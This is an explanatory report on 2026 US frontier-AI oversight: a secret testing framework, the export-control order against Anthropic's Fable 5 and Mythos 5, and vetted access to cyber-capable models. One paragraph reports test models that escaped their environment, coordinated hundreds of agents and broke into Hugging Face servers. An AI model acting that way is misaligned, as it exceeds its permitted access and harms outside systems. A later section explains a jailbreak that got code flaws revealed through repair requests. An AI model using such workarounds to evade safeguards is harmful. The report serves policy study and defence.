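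The next day White House staff briefed selected companies on the framework. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants, though the list may be incomplete. Attending the briefing did not mean agreeing to submit a model. Many companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to be left out. Semafor had reported before the meeting that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, which suggests that companies with CAISI agreements would find much of it familiar.

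Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from Axios' sources. They said that it defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly explain either phrase. This definition may be broader than the order's, which mentions only cyber capabilities. It also excludes open-weight models, and the framework states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The exclusion protects open development from a review that could turn into a licensing requirement. But developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it, so testing before release would be most useful for these models.

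In September more than two dozen organisations of the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, signed a letter asking for the text of the White House framework for testing AI models, Semafor reported. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the White House had still not released it.

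Protect Democracy had asked four agencies for the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued on 1 September. The government soon produced 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement in the case that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the national cyber director's office declined to hand over key documents despite the agreement.

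As a result, outsiders know almost nothing about how the framework has worked since August. Protect Democracy alleges "on information and belief" that each new frontier model now goes through it. That legal phrase means a party believes a claim but has not yet proved it. The government does not appear to have named any model that the NSA director has designated, or any that did not qualify. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 in June came before the framework existed, though people sometimes cite it as an example of the review.

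A review timed to a release can miss failures that happen earlier. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About 1,200 AI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. The 30-day review would not have helped, because OpenAI had not yet released the models to anyone. OpenAI and two outside research groups published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy contrasts this openness with the framework, under which people now working on such failures cannot find out whether the government tests for them.

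### The September pact and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump met the heads of leading technology companies at the White House, and six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft, which took part in the August briefing, is not among them.

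The pact has four points and relies on the companies' own controls. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reports protections against unintended access to systems, an evident concern after the Hugging Face attack. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Unlike the order, the pact covers how a company behaves between releases. But its "morally binding" commitments have no legal force, and an auditor hired by a company is less free than a government tester to report bad news.

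Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". News of a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, came on 4 October. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

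At the start of December, Clayton had the broadest title in American AI policy, but authority over the review was divided. The order predates the force and gives it no role. The NSA director still decides which models are covered, the Treasury leads on the clearinghouse, and the national cyber director's office is responsible for the framework's documents. CAISI's staff also report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). No public document identifies which of these offices could settle a developer's complaint about its review.

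### The argument over secrecy

According to TechRadar, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret. This argument is persuasive for the benchmark, because developers who knew the tasks could train their models on them, as DeepSeek may have done with well-known public tests. Foreign governments would also learn from a published threshold which hacking skills the NSA considers dangerous.

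The White House has a good argument for withholding the tests, but it does not apply to the procedure. A developer cannot cheat on a test by learning when the 30 days begin or how officials choose partners. The White House has offered little public justification for withholding these rules. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and Protect Democracy says it wants only the unclassified part: the text, the participants, the terms and the criteria for access.

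Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy also favours the large companies that have read the rules. A smaller developer whose next model might cross the threshold cannot plan for a process it has never seen, or judge whether joining would be worth the delay. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders will not learn the criteria, the partners or even which companies are involved.

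Supporters of the voluntary design say it lets officials examine models early without making every developer wait for permission. BGR calls it "a workable starting point", though it grants that some will dislike the 30 days. A company that joins may also get closer help from the security agencies in return for answering more probing questions about how it built its model. The drawback is that the review covers only developers who volunteer. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

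Some critics doubt that the review is voluntary in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Fortune (2026) that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than anything under Biden. Their argument rests on powers outside the order. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Every company at the August briefing knew this had happened, though it cannot have been a punishment for refusing the review, which did not yet exist.

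The government is also a large customer, and NSPM-11 will make it a larger one. A developer that declined the review might reasonably worry about losing government contracts, especially since Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that limited how their technology could be used. No company is known to have refused the review, so it is unclear whether a refusal would lead to lost contracts.

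The benchmark's narrowness may matter more than its secrecy, though it draws less attention. The benchmark in Section 3 measures only hacking ability, so a model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall below the threshold. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements, but the order's provisions for a month of government access and for trusted partners would not apply. The reported framework uses the vaguer term "national security risks", which could close this gap if officials interpret it to cover such models.

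### Outside assessors and published criteria

Mingyan Liu makes a more specific criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA helps write the benchmark and its director decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The NSA could waste the developer's time and the government's effort by designating a model wrongly, or let a dangerous one be released without safeguards by failing to designate it. Developers also cannot check whether the NSA treats them all alike, which gives them less reason to volunteer.

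Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, non-profit bodies that do classified work for the government, do the testing. The four candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The developer would give its model to one of the centres, which would test it on an isolated system. For each standard, the centre would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA director would still make the decision, but the centre's independent evidence would be on file. Federal agencies already buy cloud services in a similar way, with independent assessors checking the security and officials accepting or rejecting the risk.

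NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners after public comment. An applicant would have to show that it does important work for critical infrastructure, can keep the model secure and will log its use. It would also have to show that the public benefit matches the commercial advantage it gains. Liu cites the government's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which began in 2021 without clear membership rules and drew its first members largely from the biggest cloud and security companies. Its parent agency's advisers later told it to clarify how others could join.

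The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the testing would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, for 15 to 30 evaluations annually. Even the low end of the first-year estimate is three times CAISI's whole budget. Writing the criteria would cost about $2.5 million. The research centres would be independent of the developers but less independent of the NSA, because the Defense Department sponsors them and includes the NSA. Liu accepts that they are "not perfectly insulated" but thinks they are better than an agency that checks its own work.

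Liu concedes that coordination between agencies under the proposal would probably take longer, but does not say how many days it would add. The Defense Department would have to issue a task order, the centre would have to install and test the model, and the NSA would have to read the report before its director could decide. Fitting these steps into the 30 days would leave testers less time with the model, while completing them beforehand would make developers wait longer, which they objected to in May.

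## The export-control order that took two Claude models offline

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. He used export-control powers that Executive Order 14409 had left in place. Within five hours, Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. It lifted the controls 18 days later, before any court could rule on whether they were lawful.

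### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times and heard no objection. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites another person close to Anthropic, who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side. If they are right, cooperating with testing before the release did not keep Anthropic from losing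 the product three days after it.

Relations between Anthropic and officials were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that they had approved to use Mythos.

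Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, set off the final dispute. Its researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, during a call on another subject, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about other companies' models. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

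Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. and was told to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", but was given no details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

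The letter barred only foreigners, wherever they were, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. The R Street Institute points out that customers register with little more than an email address and that anyone can disguise their location with cheap software.

### Licences, deemed exports and private letters

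An export licence is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular destination. Most American products don't need one. The Export Administration Regulations require one for many dual-use goods, some software, and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system.

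An export can take place without anything leaving the country. If an American company shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in its California office, the regulations treat the disclosure as an export to India, because the engineer could take that knowledge home. The company may need a licence for this "deemed export", as lawyers call it. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents. It explains how an order about exports could apply to a foreign programmer at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters.

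BIS normally changes its rules by publishing the changes, but it can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter. This privately notifies the company that it now needs a licence for something that previously required none. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was also an "is informed" letter, but it covered nearly everyone who is not American.

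### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. He threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply. He cited one regulation and one statute, and critics have found problems with both.

The regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" in certain countries. The text, which BIS publishes as *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and adds two groups of countries under heavy US restrictions. Canada and Japan are not among them, yet the letter cut off Canadians and Japanese.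 The definition of the end use is also narrow, because the item has to help develop, make, operate or maintain listed military equipment that supports an intelligence service. A Russian officer using Fable to break into a power company would not obviously meet that test.

The order did nothing to stop a Chinese agent from asking an American to type questions and pass on the answers. This weakens an argument Commerce could make for covering all foreigners, which is that a ban limited to Chinese users would achieve little because a Chinese agent can open an account from London. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the fear of foreign military intelligence a factual basis. But it finds no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their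 country or purpose.

The statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the Commerce Department control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and it allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". This provision fits the letter better than the regulation does. However, the US Code's *Title 50* lets the department control only technologies that the government has first identified through a process involving several departments and a public comment period.

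Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not require sign-off from other departments. But the statute requires the departments to work together earlier, when they decide which technologies count as emerging, and Kessler's reported testimony did not address whether they had done so for these models.

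Two exemptions might also have helped Anthropic. The regulations do not cover published software, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a plausible argument for Anthropic. Section 4817 also forbids the department to control anything protected by a law on the free exchange of "informational materials", and a customer that sued over the order argued that this covered Fable. The exemption for published software looks weaker, because Anthropic let the public use Fable but never published the software, and it did not offer Mythos 5 to the public.

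### Whether using a model is an export

The objection with the widest consequences is that Anthropic had not exported anything. Customers receive Fable's answers but never its weights. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a foreigner who uses software on an American server has not received an export of it. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June and that the industry has relied on them widely. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use, so its supporters evidently thought the bureau lacked that power.

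Deemed exports raise a similar difficulty. They require a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. Harvard Law Review expects the department to reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation. The regulations treat a comparable case differently, though. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that computers run does not count as a deemed export, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

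Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, makes the best case for the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he calls its authority plausible and separates three things the government might control. The first is the model's weights, which are the clearest example of technology, but controlling them would affect only foreign employees who handle them, because customers never do. The second is the model's answers. A working exploit might count as information necessary to use a controlled hacking tool, and the user certainly receives it. The third is all access to the model. To justify cutting that off, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too unreliable to stop the dangerous answers.

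Rozenshtein was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter turned out to restrict the models themselves, without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone use. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with court decisions that treat published code as protected speech. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless (2026), sets out the opposite view that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that the cautious course is to stop a possible export first and settle the technical merits later. That is a reasonable argument for acting quickly, but it does not establish that answering a question is an export. Based on the published material, the government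 had a fair argument for controlling some of what Mythos can produce, but a weak one for barring all foreigners from a filtered version of it.

No judge has decided the point. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada who used Fable, sued on 23 June, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the company planned to ask for an injunction. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

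On 18 June, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin had already sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The four members of Congress asked for the department's full legal authority, the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of the agencies that carried them out. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when the models could return. They requested answers by 26 June.

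### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security specialist who runs the firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In her account, which Kahn (2026) summarises in *'Fix this code'*, Fable refused to search a program for security flaws but agreed to repair it. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so the repairs showed the researchers where the flaws were. Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

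Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same flaws as Fable. All of the models Anthropic tested, at least eight, could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for anyone with Amazon's report to check.

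Moussouris reached a similar conclusion, telling Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report and that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders ask. About 100 security professionals, from companies including Nvidia, Adobe and Google, signed an open letter calling for the controls to end. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good". The signatories seem to have relied mostly on their general experience with such models, so Moussouris's reading of the report is better evidence about what Amazon found.

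The government saw the finding as far more serious. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials told Axios that other companies' models were no threat to national security because none had reached the level of Mythos. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that officials were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

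The two sides were partly arguing about different risks. Anthropic showed that the answers Amazon obtained were ordinary. Officials worried about what else Fable might produce, since it runs on the same model as Mythos 5 and one of its filters had failed within days. Their worry had some basis. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK's AISI had jailbroken Fable for single exchanges within hours, before launch, and for longer autonomous tasks within days. Anthropic had reported this itself. But nobody had found a universal jailbreak, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) stressed, and the government has not published evidence that anyone used Fable to reach Mythos's most dangerous abilities.

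Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The only public account of CAISI's findings comes from Anthropic, which said the centre's researchers had tested Fable's original and later safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did judge the original safeguards that way, it is hard to see how its work could have supported the order. Perhaps officials relied on an earlier or classified assessment, but none is public.

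Because of the missing evidence, some critics suspect that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The R Street Institute asks why the department did not restrict GPT-5.5 if the same technique worked on it. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios it had not helped that Anthropic consulted Moussouris, whom officials considered a "radical Democrat". The Pentagon had separately labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In August, a California judge found the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic unlawful and called the record behind them "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A narrower case over a different rule was still pending in Washington at the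 time (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026), and the appeals court there ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

None of this proves that the June order was retaliation. The administration had approved earlier access to Mythos, several companies besides Amazon had raised concerns, and officials negotiated with Anthropic almost every day until they reached a settlement.

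### The return of the models

Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos was the less protected model, but the government knew who would be using it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

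The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the few answers that still get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

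Moussouris had predicted that the technique "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She was right about at least the second point. The classifier does stop the technique, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to the method in the report, so it gives little indication of how well the classifier would stop other methods.

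Anthropic also made commitments to the government. When a new model significantly advances the frontier in an area that matters to national security, the company will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the testers. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and show them its reports on hostile activity before publication. It promised computing power for government research and said it would join the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. It also committed to working with other developers towards a shared voluntary standard for security and testing.

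Some of these commitments extended work that Anthropic had been doing with CAISI for nearly two years. The company did not say how many days of early access it would give, and it did not promise to hold back a model if officials objected. Still, Lutnick cited its commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" when he eased the order. Anthropic was therefore making these promises while the department controlled two of its products. According to S&P Global, Kessler later told the House committee that any developer that skips the voluntary review should expect that the bureau can restrict its models by other means.

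In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported a power to block dangerous releases, provided that Congress set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that a narrow jailbreak was not reason enough to take a product used by hundreds of millions of people offline, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

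### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute had lasted partly because nobody had agreed on how to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures and add the scores to find its level.

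| Measure | Question | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | One technique works on many targets |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns it into an attack? | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn it? | It is already public |

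Assessors may not lower the resulting level, but they may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to block it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed how serious they are.

Capability gain matters most, because Anthropic rates a jailbreak that scores zero on it CJS-0 without scoring it further. If weaker models could indeed do everything in Amazon's report, the finding that took Fable offline would get this rating, the lowest on the scale. The technique was simple and easy to discover, so it would probably have scored high on the last two measures, but they would not have counted. The draft therefore adopts Anthropic's side of the June argument. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible, but the developer would decide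 which tools to compare it with.

CNAS proposes giving that job to the government. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, and test them on models from across the industry. They would rate each jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it holds up over long autonomous tasks, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people could use it. The response would depend on the rating, ranging from a routine fix to identity checks on users to cutting off public access. Under such a procedure, officials could have tested Amazon's technique on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 themselves before sending Anthropic the letter.

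## Who gets the restricted models in the United States

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, so it had to choose who would get the model. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI both had application forms and published rules for access to their strongest hacking tools. US officials had also begun to help decide who got access, but the government still kept its own criteria for early access secret.

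### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could use the model to search their own programs and open-source code for flaws, and to test their own systems by attacking them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

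On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, bringing the total to about 200. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name them. The total does not match the press account of the June dispute, in which officials had approved 111 organisations and Anthropic had added about 50 more. The two counts may refer to different dates or kinds of member, but outsiders cannot check without a list of names.

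Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that many organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. A security company with Mythos can find flaws that its competitors miss, so Anthropic's choices affected who won business as well as who was safer.

Officials also became involved in admissions. Anthropic said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) that it was expanding Glasswing with "our partners in the U.S. Government". The expansion focused on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. In October the company began moving Glasswing's members into the top tier of a larger programme that takes applications.

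### One model in two forms

Anthropic's later releases keep the design of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are two forms of one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Fable's safeguards cover cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in either field can apply for Mythos, on which Anthropic relaxes the safeguards for their work. If a customer submits a program to Fable and asks for a working exploit, Fable's classifiers should block the request, but an approved penetration tester who makes the same request on Mythos should get an answer.

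This design lets Anthropic sell the model's other abilities to everyone. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene, so most scientists lose little by using the public version. But only a filter keeps the public from the restricted abilities, a weakness that worried officials in June.

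OpenAI relaxes safeguards on its general models for vetted users and also trains separate models for security work. One of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of advanced hacking requests in OpenAI's own tests, far more than the standard GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* (Jungco, 2026). Much of that difference probably came from Sol's refusals, since a version of Sol with fewer refusals did best in another test, where OpenAI had the models develop flaws in the V8 browser engine into full exploits. That result was with a limit of 300 turns, and the gap narrowed at 600.

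Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5, which it sells to the public, scored 67.6% on the cybersecurity benchmark CyScenarioBench with its safeguards off, ahead of the restricted Mythos 5.1 at 61.7%. These results suggest that refusals matter more than the choice of model, and that withholding only the top model would do little to limit access to these cybersecurity skills. Both companies now require vetting before they relax safeguards on their ordinary models as well.

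Biology researchers apply separately, through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which the company announced with Mythos 5.1, according to George Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. One attraction is protein design, where Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, a common step in developing drugs. Approval in one field does not carry over to the other, so a hospital that wanted Mythos both to defend its network and to help its laboratory would have to apply twice.

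### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's current rules for security work date from 6 October, when it split its programme into three tiers. Every tier includes Mythos 5.2 and recent Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the tier determines which kinds of work the safeguards allow.

Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and confirming reported flaws. Both organisations and individuals can apply, and the individuals can include independent researchers and people who hunt for flaws for rewards. An individual shows government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

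Red Team Access allows authorised break-in tests and the writing of exploits. Only organisations can apply, and they must provide evidence that they do such work. A testing firm can show a recent credit for finding a flaw or an accreditation from a recognised body. A company's in-house team names its leader, gives its size and documents the company's security programme. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Admitted organisations must run background checks on their staff and use devices they control.

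Specialized Access is for attack tests on systems such as power grids, aircraft operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and applicants must explain what they cannot do in the tier below. Anthropic reviews every application in depth "in collaboration with the US government", but it doesn't say whether officials can veto an applicant or only advise.

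Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand is delaying Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Some requests are off limits in every tier, including requests for help with mass destruction of data, extortion and physical damage. The company warns members that its classifiers will sometimes block permitted work.

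An identity check reveals little about what an applicant will do later, and someone might steal an approved account. Anthropic therefore limits Red Team Access to 75 people per organisation and Specialized Access to 25. It also stores members' prompts and the model's answers to look for misuse, by default for 30 days with Mythos. Automated systems flag suspicious activity for people to review. However, organisations that already had an exemption from data retention can keep it for their internal use of Mythos 5.2, which leaves Anthropic with less to examine if someone misuses one of their accounts.

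### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began vetting security workers before Anthropic did. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited arrangement for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The rules prohibited stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission, and OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work. In April it expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, TestingCatalog reported. The programme was then much larger than Glasswing, though not all members got the most permissive models.

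In August OpenAI divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds the specialised models and covers penetration testing and exploit development. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had struggled with high refusal rates from the leading models.

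Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid account, proof of identity and a physical security key, a small device used when signing in so that a stolen password alone is not enough to get into the account. OpenAI began requiring existing individual members to use a key on 1 October. Red is open only to businesses, which go through stronger verification, although a few individuals have access as an exception.

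OpenAI publishes less detailed criteria than Anthropic. It considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion could favour a large security company over a hospital that only wants to protect itself. Buying other OpenAI products does not guarantee admission. Members may not pass their access on to customers and are not automatically exempt from data retention.

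| Access | Who may apply | What it allows | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | No default cap on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | 25 users; US government joins the review |
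| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some general models | Not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Penetration testing, GPT-5.6-Cyber, fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Neither company's access rules give a current number of members. The best figures remain about 200 for Glasswing in June, and thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams for OpenAI in April. OpenAI's figures describe the scale it was aiming for, so they may not be a count of people admitted.

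### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the export controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced at the administration's request that it was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 government-approved customers. AsiaOne noted that OpenAI had not named any of them.

OpenAI judged that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, so the limits the government requested were tighter than OpenAI's safety policy required. OpenAI described the model as better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, but acknowledged that it might pose unforeseen risks in combination with other tools. The company complied with the government's request, but said it did not believe "this kind of government access process" should become "the long-term default". It called the preview a short-term step and said it was working with officials on a repeatable process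 for later models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

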